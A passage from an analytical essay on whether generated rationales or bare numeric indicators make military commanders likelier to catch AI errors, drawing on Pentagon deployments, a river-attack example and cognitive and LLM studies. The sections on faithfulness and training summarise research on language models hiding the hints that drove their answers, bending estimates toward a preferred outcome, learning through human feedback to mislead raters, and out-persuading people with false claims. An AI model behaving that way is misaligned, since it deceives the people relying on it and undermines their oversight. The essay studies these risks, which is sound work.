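# Written AI explanations and bare numbers: which makes commanders more likely to accept errors?

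## What the commander is shown, and how reliance on it is measured

Military staffs have long reduced reports to numbers or grades for the officer who has to decide. A bare indicator is a computed score, count, rating or probability that reaches the commander without a written argument for it. Examples include readiness scores, counts of destroyed vehicles and the letter grades that the Hamlet Evaluation System gave to villages in South Vietnam. A language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, answers a question with a conclusion and a paragraph of reasons, in prose like that of a competent staff officer. A generated rationale is prose that a language model writes to support a conclusion or recommendation.

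Written explanations and bare numbers are both sometimes wrong, and the commander, or more often someone on the staff, has to notice. The dispute is over whether a written explanation makes a wrong conclusion easier or harder to catch. Intuition is little help, because a reader can check the reasons but can also be persuaded by them.

### Language models in staff work

The change is recent in the US military. In December 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, opened GenAI.mil, a secure platform on which its people can use commercial language models. It had more than a million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as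 Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. The newest figure, from September, is more than 2 million users in a single week, out of a workforce of about 3 million. It comes from the Pentagon's top AI officer, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These are the department's own counts, and the February figure covers everyone since launch, while the September figure covers one week. They don't measure how much users rely on the answers.

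At first GenAI.mil carried only a military version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok, both for sensitive but unclassified work (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Much of that work is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". These uses are not very close to battlefield decisions, but the department also wants to put GenAI.mil on networks at higher classification levels, according to Edwards.

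Agent Network comes much closer to the commander. The department announced it on 25 June 2026 as a set of software agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options "within seconds", a phrase quoted in Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026). The agents will also recommend courses of action, or candidate plans, and US Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the project, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. Officials stress that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That assurance covers who decides, but not how well a commander can tell a good option from a bad one when both arrive in seconds. The department also promises "clearly presented options", which could mean a ranked list or a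 page of prose.

The Air Force has compared planning tools with human planners in a series of short experiments called DASH. In the third, held in September 2025 at an unclassified site of the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, six company teams and one in-house team worked with American, Canadian and British operators. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action met that standard.

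An article in War on the Rocks qualifies that comparison in two ways. The 97 percent was a single vendor's result, and that vendor had normalised the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before running its software on the problem. The experiment was also a two-week sprint, far from a test of a deployed system. Col. John Ohlund, who led the effort, added in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the planners faced problems chosen to be outside their normal training, and that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. It is also unclear whether the winning tool was a language model, though Ohlund's remarks about the risk of language models inventing output suggest that some of the tools used them.

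In an earlier round, the tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the machine plans would have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude explained that the faults were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Someone reading a plan quickly can easily miss a mistake like that. The figures the Air Force released for the two rounds cover speed and the quality of the plans, but not how often operators rejected the bad plans they saw. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a participant in the third round, told Henley that her trust in the system grew because some outputs were "about 80% solutions". More trust is welcome if operators place it in the parts of the output that are correct.

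Newer reports are again about speed. In November 2026 the head of the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force described an agent that cut the time needed to write a spot report (a short account of an event as it happens) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Oversight has moved more slowly. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's own plan were incomplete in April. A report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship, according to Hindustan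 Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays CNN.

The article in War on the Rocks predicts that better models may make the problem worse, because more coherent output can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning. To test this conjecture about readers, an experimenter needs to choose carefully what they see and how to measure their reliance on it.

### One judgement, four displays

In a hypothetical case, an AI aid predicts that an enemy brigade will attack across a river within 48 hours, and the commander must decide whether to move the reserve.

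The simplest display is a single figure on a screen, such as a 0.78 probability that a brigade will attack. It comes with no reasoning that a sceptic could dispute, but it can be checked against the model's record, by seeing whether attacks followed about 78 percent of the time when the model gave roughly 0.78. For brigade attacks there may be too few past cases to tell, which would leave the commander with little more than the number. The figure does at least show uncertainty, since 0.78 implies a 22 percent chance that the brigade will not attack.

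The aid could show the same figure with its inputs and weights. Suppose that it scores four signs from 0 to 1 and adds them up by weight:

- bridging equipment moved forward: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27
- ammunition stocks: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24
- radio silence: 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14
- drone flights over the crossing sites: 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.13

The sum is 0.78. A sceptic can now ask who reported the ammunition, and when. If that report is five days old and a fresh one would put the score at 0.30, the total drops to 0.63. The sceptic can also ask why radio silence counts for a fifth, why fuel is not on the list, and why anyone should read a weighted sum as a probability. This is still a bare indicator by the definition above, because it comes with its workings but no written argument.

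The screen could instead read "Move the reserve to the river tonight." This is a black-box recommendation, which is advice to do or decide something, given without reasons. It hides more than the bare figure does, because it combines a judgement of how likely the attack is with a judgement of how bad it would be to have the reserve in the wrong place. A commander could accept the 0.78 and still keep the reserve back if moving it would expose a town to the south. A commander who doubts the recommendation can do little except ask for the reasons or compare it with the staff's own estimate.

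The last display is a generated rationale:

> The enemy brigade will probably attack across the river within 48 hours. Its bridging equipment has moved forward, its ammunition stocks have grown since Monday, and its radios have gone quiet, as they did before the attack in March. Drone flights over both crossing sites suggest final reconnaissance. An exercise would not require ammunition on this scale. The reserve should move to the river tonight.

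Here the sceptic can ask questions that the number would never have prompted, such as whether the radios really went quiet before the attack in March, or how much ammunition an exercise takes. An intelligence officer could settle either one with a telephone call. Other questions have become harder to think of. The paragraph gives no date for the ammunition report and no weights, and "probably" might mean 0.55 or 0.95. Fuel is missing here too, but the omission is harder to notice than in a list of four items, because a smooth paragraph looks complete.

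The written explanation raises a further doubt, because a language model can write a plausible case for a conclusion it reached in some other way. This doubt hardly arises with the weighted figure, which is calculated from its inputs, so changing one changes the total. A stated reason's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and nobody can judge that from the prose alone. One rough check on the prose would be to ask for an equally confident paragraph arguing that the brigade will stay put. If that paragraph reads just as well, the quality of the writing is not evidence of what the brigade will do.

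Human-factors engineers use the term agent transparency for a display that shows an operator an automated agent's plan, reasoning and uncertainty. The weighted figure and the paragraph each partly do this, in different forms. A commander who does better with the paragraph than with the bare 0.78 may have benefited only from learning about the bridging equipment, not from the prose. To isolate the effect of the prose, an experimenter would compare the paragraph with the weighted figure, with the same four signs and the same advice in both.

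### Counting acceptances and errors

Overreliance is when a commander accepts an aid's advice that is wrong, and underreliance is when they reject advice that is right. Discrimination is how well a person accepts right advice while rejecting wrong advice, which is different from how often they accept advice overall. For example, someone who accepts all advice never underrelies but has no discrimination.

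Automation bias, which is easily confused with overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated aid without seeking contrary information, or despite having it. Suppose that a patrol has found the bridging trucks empty. A commander who never asks for the patrol's report, or who reads it and still moves the reserve because the aid advised it, shows automation bias, even if the brigade then attacks and the advice proves right. A commander who checks everything available, finds nothing amiss and accepts advice that turns out to be wrong shows overreliance without automation bias.

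Another example with invented numbers shows the difference between accepting more recommendations and judging them better. An aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the commander sees them in one of two formats, A or B.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| All acceptances (of 100) | 68 | 86 |
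| Errors caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong one costs 10 and rejecting a right one costs 1 | 100 | 148 |

The commander is more accurate with format B, making 78 correct decisions (72 right recommendations accepted and 6 wrong ones rejected) against 72 with format A (60 and 12). But with format B the commander catches half as many errors and is worse at telling right advice from wrong. With format A, the commander accepts 75 percent of the right advice and 40 percent of the wrong, a gap of 35 points. With format B, the rates are 90 and 70 percent, a gap of 20 points. Accuracy still rises because four in five recommendations are right, so accepting more of them produces more correct decisions, whatever the reason for accepting them. A commander who accepted all 100 without reading them would make 80 correct decisions, more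 than with either format, but would catch none of the 20 errors.

Whether format B is an improvement therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose rejecting a right recommendation does one unit of harm and accepting a wrong one does ten. Format A then does 100 units of harm, 20 from rejected right advice and 80 from accepted errors, while format B does 148, 8 from rejected right advice and 140 from accepted errors. The two formats break even when the ratio is two to one, and above that format A does less harm. At ten to one the commander would do best to switch the aid off, since refusing all 80 right recommendations does only 80 units of harm. For a routine contracting memo the ratio may well be below two, which would make format B the sensible choice, but it is hard to believe the ratio is that low for a decision to commit the reserve.

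Accuracy also depends on how often the aid is right, which the experimenter sets. If the commander's acceptance rates stay the same but the aid is right only half the time, format A gives 67.5 correct decisions in 100 and format B gives 60, reversing the earlier ranking. The two formats are equally accurate when the aid is right two times in three.

So a study that reports only accuracy, or only how often people accepted the advice, cannot show whether written reasons help people catch errors. Readers need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. Records from the field have the same limitation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US Congress, according to Military Times. A log of approvals counts only acceptances, and it would have looked better with format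 B.

There are three views on how written reasons affect those two rates. The first is that generated rationales weaken checking, because well-written reasons persuade and because people can mistake processing fluency, the ease with which they read or understand something, for a sign that it is true. The second is that rationales strengthen checking, because they give a staff officer specific claims to test, which a bare number does not. The third is that the form of the advice matters less than the time, effort and access it takes to find out whether the advice is right. On this view, people will catch errors where checking is easy and miss them where it is hard, whether the aid gave them a number or a page of prose.

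## The case that written rationales make errors harder to catch

People who distrust generated rationales think that most of what a paragraph of reasons adds to a bare 0.78 is grounds for agreeing, whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Christopher Koch, an independent researcher who reviewed studies of how people use language models, writes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) of "verbosity as false epistemic authority", meaning that readers take length and polish for expertise. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view from a large experiment in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. The War on the Rocks prediction that coherent output will hide weak assumptions applies the same worry to military planning.

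None of these writers makes the whole argument, and Koch adds that an explanation can help if it shows readers where their reasoning differs from the model's. The strongest version of the argument combines several causes, each of which could by itself make a reader miss an error. The evidence is much better for some causes than for others.

### Easy reading and good stories

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how the ease of taking in a claim, or processing fluency, affects whether people believe it, usually with trivia. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. People also find a claim more believable when they have encountered it before,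 probably because familiar claims are easier to take in. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Ease of reading is a reasonable cue. A confused staff paper often comes from an officer who hasn't worked the problem out, so readers learn to distrust muddled prose. A language model writes clearly about nearly everything, including things it has got wrong, so its errors don't prompt that distrust. The laboratory effect is small, though, and it appears with statements that people have few other ways to judge. An intelligence officer who has followed the enemy brigade for months has other ways to judge claims about it.

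Coherence causes a separate problem, because people can mistake it for probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply as a philosophy student about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85 percent of respondents wrongly chose the feminist bank teller. If 100 women fit the description and 5 of them are bank tellers, any feminist bank tellers must be among those 5. If there are 4 of them, the probabilities are 5 percent for "bank teller" and 4 percent for "feminist bank teller", and no other numbers could make the longer description more probable. People make this mistake, called the conjunction fallacy, because they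 judge probability by how well a description fits the story about Linda, and adding feminism improves the fit.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave professional forecasters a question much closer to staff work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, even though a suspension following an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

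The river case from the previous section can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the probability of an attack within 48 hours really is 0.78. The aid's written rationale is that the brigade will attack on Thursday night to cut the supply road before the rain. If such an attack has a 0.6 probability of coming on Thursday night, and a Thursday night attack has a 0.7 probability of being meant to cut the supply road, the probability of the full story is 0.78 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.33. A commander may well feel surer of the full story than of the bare 0.78, because it gives the attack a time and a purpose.

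A written rationale can include real evidence, such as a report that bridging equipment has moved forward, that can justify judging an attack more likely. The fallacy concerns details that the story adds to its prediction. Critics have also argued that many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". If so, they are answering a different question. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when they asked for counts out of 100 people instead of probabilities, which slightly favours numbers over prose.

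### A question that already has an answer

An officer who sees only the number 0.78 will want to know the reasons for it. To find out, the officer has to check the inputs or call the intelligence section, and may come across the report from the patrol that found the bridging trucks empty. A generated rationale gives the officer reasons before the officer looks for them. This saves half an hour if the reasons are good, but if they are bad, the officer has skipped the search that might have turned up the patrol's report.

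In the best-known experiment on empty reasons, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, adding "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, won about as much agreement as a real reason and much more than no reason. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites this as evidence that an explanation can sway people whatever its quality. But when the request was for twenty pages, the empty reason did no better than none. People seem to have listened more carefully when the favor was larger, and a commander deciding whether to commit the reserve has far more at stake than they did.

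Koch also reports a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those who trusted the tool more said they put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities said they did more to evaluate its output. These are self-reports, and some people may have trusted the tool because it had done well on easy tasks.

None of this shows that readers stop searching because a written explanation has satisfied them. The idea is plausible, and much of the case for distrusting rationales depends on it, but there is little direct evidence for it. A proper test would record which reports an officer opened before accepting the advice, with and without the written reasons.

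### Length and confident wording

The persuasiveness of good prose would do little harm if good prose came mostly with right answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones by the explanation. The 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations for academic multiple-choice questions or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also recorded each model's internal probability for its answer, which the participants did not see.

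Discrimination measures how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one when one of each is picked at random. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants were not shown, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they carried far more information about which answers were wrong than readers got from the explanations. The experiment did not test whether people would have used those numbers well.

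In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants were more confident with short explanations than with the bare sentence, and most confident with long ones, but their discrimination did not improve. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence, and the statistics favoured no real difference. Because the nine-word sentence resembles a verbal confidence rating, this is one of the closest existing comparisons between a generated rationale and a bare indicator.

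Both scores are low partly by design, because the researchers had models sound sure or unsure regardless of whether the answer was likely to be right. The participants also knew little that would help them check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. The researchers told the trivia group not to look anything up. The experiment shows that longer explanations reassure people who cannot check them, but it doesn't show how an officer with a telephone and a map would do.

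Wording can give readers good information if someone makes it match the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in their data where the two matched, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. In those cases, calibration (how closely confidence matches the actual rate of right answers) and discrimination both improved, but the participants' own answers were no more accurate.

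Models on their own are poor at matching how sure they sound to how often they are right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three models on 7,494 questions in each of five languages, with a phrase in every answer to show how sure the model was. When GPT-4o used its strongest wording, which conveys near certainty, it was wrong about 15 percent of the time (11 percent in English and 18 percent in Mandarin). For two Llama models from Meta, the figures were 39 and 49 percent. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, but the Llama models' wording was almost no guide to their accuracy. All three models date from 2024. Current models get more of these questions right, but that does not make their phrasing a better guide to the ones they get wrong.

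The same team showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the model or look the answer up. In every language, people relied on confident openings often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong answers. They were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedging is common in Japanese. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether people stop searching early, since looking the answer up was one of the choices. But participants saw only how confident the opening sounded, without any reasons for the answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people rely even more on answers with no marker of confidence, which is how models usually write unless someone asks for one.

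The main reply to this argument is that a bare confidence score can be just as badly calibrated. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) asked two small models factual questions and had each rate its confidence in its own answers from 0 to 99. On one set of questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 49 points for a Qwen model and 57 points for a Llama model. With a gap that large, answers rated 90 might be correct only 40 percent of the time. These models have about three billion parameters, far fewer than the systems on GenAI.mil are likely to have, so the figures should not be applied to those systems. Still, a commander who saw a confidence score of 90 from a model like this would be worse off than one who read a hedged paragraph.

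People who prefer numbers can answer that a score that is always too high is easy to correct. Zhao and colleagues traced much of the inflation to a small set of components inside each model, and adjusting them cut the gap to 11 points for Qwen and 2 for Llama. But Steyvers and colleagues showed that wording can be corrected too, so numbers are only more convenient here. Good calibration is also not enough to catch errors. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't help anyone find the wrong answers.

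The reply refutes the view that numbers are safe in themselves. How informative a number is depends on where it comes from. A probability read from inside the model, or a rate calculated from past predictions, can be much more informative than a written rationale, but a number the model writes when asked how sure it is may be no more informative than the words "I am sure".

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

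Checking the reasons is a good way to check a conclusion if the conclusion depends on them. Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by planting a cause that they control. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. If the model answers B the first time and C the second, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the professor. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where it does. If the model switches to C and gives three sensible-looking arguments from chemistry without mentioning the professor, its explanation is unfaithful.

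*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Ordinary models rarely mentioned the hint. Reasoning models mentioned it much more often, though still not very often. Later that year, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

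Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 70 percent of those cases. The best model reached 90 percent and the worst 40. These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's hints were blunter than Chen's, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test but 39 in Chen's. When Young classified the same answers differently, the overall rate rose from 70 to 83 percent. So it would be a mistake to treat any of these rates as a measure of a model's honesty.

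Models mentioned a stolen answer key in 79 percent of the cases where it had changed their answer, the professor's opinion in 54 percent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in 36 percent. The two hints they mentioned less often are the ones that matter more for staff work, because many staff officers will tell a model what the general thinks or attach yesterday's estimate.

Young also compared the working with the final answer, which is the part a user normally reads. The hint appeared in about 87 percent of the working and 29 percent of the final answers, by a rough keyword count. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it appeared in 93 percent of the working and none of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Short answers may simply leave out most of the working anyway, but the reader misses the hint in either case.

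Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted a thought in a model's reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Einstein. This reliably changed the answers. When the planted thought was extreme, Qwen3-8B disclosed it in 1 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 5 percent and Qwen3-235B in 18 percent. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed plausible thoughts more often, in 35 percent of cases.

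*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that all of these tests rely on an artificial, planted cue. Real prompts contain many influences that nobody is looking for. The same paper cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and then whether Y is greater than X, and the models sometimes answered yes to both, with reasoning to support each answer. In one task from the more recent *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to make an estimate that could fall on a good or a bad side of a threshold. It frequently worked out a figure on the bad side, then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell on the good side. Military staffs do something similar when they adjust planning factors until the preferred course of action wins.

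Unfaithful reasons can make an error harder to catch when the reasons hold up when checked but the conclusion is wrong. If the reasons are true and support the conclusion, it may not matter how the model got there, just as a barrister's argument can be sound whatever the barrister believes. But suppose the prompt in the river case mentions that the general expects an attack. The model predicts one and cites the bridging equipment and the ammunition, and an officer calls round and confirms both. The general now has his own guess back with two verified facts attached, and nobody has looked for facts that point the other way. A bare number would also move with the hint, but it would give the officer no reasons to confirm, and the officer might have started by asking what else could be going on.

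### What training rewards

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. This teaches the model to give correct answers when the raters can recognize them, but otherwise it rewards answers that persuade the raters, whether or not they are correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed that training a model on human feedback can make its errors harder to catch, even when nobody intends that. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after this training. The trained model was better at convincing people that it was right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percent on questions about long passages and by 18 percent on programming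 problems. The result is two years old and comes from models that were small even then. People with more time might have caught more errors, but a battle staff is more likely to face a similar time limit.

Developers have since trained models more on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code, where a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. This removes the tired human rater but doesn't guarantee honest explanations. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues rewarded models for exploiting planted hints, the models learned to use the hints and mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Most staff judgements also have no answer key, so a rater has to judge a prediction that the enemy will attack on Thursday by how the argument reads. Rathi and colleagues also cite a suggestion from earlier work that people prefer answers that sound certain, so training on their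 preferences makes models sound certain more often. This explanation for the confident tone is still unproven.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) concerns a related problem, models departing from a source text, which its title attributes to alignment training, the training meant to make models safe and helpful. On what the paper calls opposing sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65 percent of its reasoning that the source was misinformation before departing from it. On safety and social topics, the figure was 97 percent. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without showing this in its reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 usually kept to the text. An analyst who wants an accurate summary of an enemy communiqué could instead get a corrected one, along with a responsible-sounding case for the correction. These results show that reasoning can look conscientious while the model does something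 other than what the user asked, but they aren't evidence that approval training teaches models to persuade.

### Wrong advice, with and without reasons

Danry and colleagues compared wrong advice with and without an explanation. Their 1,192 participants each judged 20 statements. About half judged news headlines and the rest judged trivia. They rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE". Others saw the label with an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Half of the explanations were deceptive, meaning they supported the wrong label. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", and the explanation supported it by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

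In the main results, from 589 people who judged headlines, a wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation's added effect was a little under half the size of the label's. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better protected. Those who called themselves knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, slightly more inclined to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

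The researchers sorted the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the label would follow if the explanation were true. "The brigade will attack, because its commander was promoted in May" would be invalid, since the promotion could be real without showing that the brigade will attack. On false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, so readers noticed bad logic to some extent. On true headlines, which the deceptive explanations tried to discredit, invalid explanations showed no such loss of persuasive force. Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to spot invalid arguments, but this would help only with errors of logic. It would not expose a valid argument from a false premise, such as one based on an ammunition report that is five days out of date.

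One reason to be careful with this study is that the researchers had GPT-3 argue for wrong labels on purpose and then picked the better efforts, whereas ordinary mistaken rationales aren't selected this way. One of the printed trivia examples also seems to have its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that flight recorders are bright orange as deceptive, although they are orange. The main results don't depend on that item. We would also expect an explanation to make a label more persuasive, which could help people when the label is right. Danry and colleagues did find that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, but they hadn't planned that comparison, and honest advice can't shift ratings as far when people already lean the right way. Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and a field experiment with MIT Solve,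 a competition for social ventures, are closer to a commander's decision because people had to act on the advice.

GPT-3 was a weak writer by current standards. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested much newer models against elite debaters and professional canvassers, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. On questions of British policy, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. In another experiment, the model persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

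The likely reason is the number of claims the models made. They wrote about 294 words per message, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants could have questioned any of these claims, but on the whole they could not tell which were false. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

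These models were trying to persuade, which a staff aid presumably is not, and the topics were matters of opinion where nobody could be shown to be wrong. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, a shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, though such slow fading doesn't help a commander who must decide that night. The most useful qualification is about length. When the researchers limited the model to messages of about 55 words at human speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached against it.

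The paragraph about the river is about that long, so a commander who reads it once is exposed to fairly little persuasion. An officer who doubts it and questions the model for fifteen minutes is exposed to much more, because every reply makes new claims. Unless those replies link to their sources or present the opposing case, the officer may end up more convinced without having checked anything.

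## The case that written rationales make errors easier to catch

People who favour written rationales can grant that good prose persuades, but they argue that a reader can disprove a stated reason more easily than a number. Some researchers have argued that explanations should therefore help users spot wrong answers, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). An officer may distrust a 0.78 probability that a brigade will move, but can seldom refute it, even if the brigade stays put. A rationale contains claims about places, units, dates and sources, and the officer may know that one of them is false.

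### One false sentence

Suppose the aid's paragraph about the river now includes this sentence:

> The brigade's bridging company reached the quarry opposite the northern crossing on Tuesday.

The staff's engineer knows that floods closed the only road to the quarry on Sunday, so the company can't have got there. The aid has mistaken an old report for a new one. When the engineer points this out, the staff stop counting the bridging equipment as evidence of an attack. In the weighted version of the score, bridging contributed 0.27 of the 0.78, so removing it leaves 0.51. An attack now looks about as likely as not, and the commander may well keep the reserve where it is.

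If the screen had shown only 0.78, the engineer would have had no reason to think about the quarry. The weighted list would have been a little better, because "bridging equipment moved forward" could prompt someone to ask where. But the engineer needed a place and a date to see that the claim was impossible.

A staff can also pass a written rationale around to people who know different things. If five officers each have an independent 20 percent chance of recognizing a false claim, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The real figure would be lower because officers who read the same reports know many of the same things, and whoever spots the mistake still has to speak up.

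The argument applies to false statements in a rationale but not to omissions. If the paragraph leaves out the patrol that found the bridging trucks empty, every sentence in it can still be true. A false reason also doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, since the other three signs still point to an attack. An officer who rejects every recommendation whose rationale contains a mistake will reject some good ones.

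Kim and colleagues found some support for the argument in an experiment with 308 people, who answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. Three of the twelve explanations for the chatbot's wrong answers contradicted themselves. People followed wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations less often than wrong answers with no explanation. Overall, though, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

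### Written reasons and review

US intelligence agencies have required written reasons from human analysts for years. The rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Under the directive, analysts must:

- identify their sources and describe their quality, including how old the information is
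- separate what the sources reported from what the analyst assumes or concludes
- state any assumption that the argument hangs on, and what follows if it is wrong
- assess plausible alternatives and acknowledge important contrary information
- explain how uncertain the judgement is, and why

The agencies must also review their products regularly against these standards. A reviewer can't do much with a conclusion alone. Vague conclusions are also hard to check because, in the directive's words, "Clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy".

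Congress demanded such reviews in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. According to the same note, agencies struggled to apply the first version of the directive, from 2007, because it required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels.

In the 2015 version, "likely" and "probably" both mean 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent. The engineer's correction would therefore move the river estimate from "likely" to "roughly even chance". The directive separates confidence in the evidence from probability, and analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. A bare 0.78 gives only the probability, so it looks the same whether it comes from a week of good reporting or a single old report.

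The generated paragraph about the river would fail most of these tests. One that came closer to passing might read:

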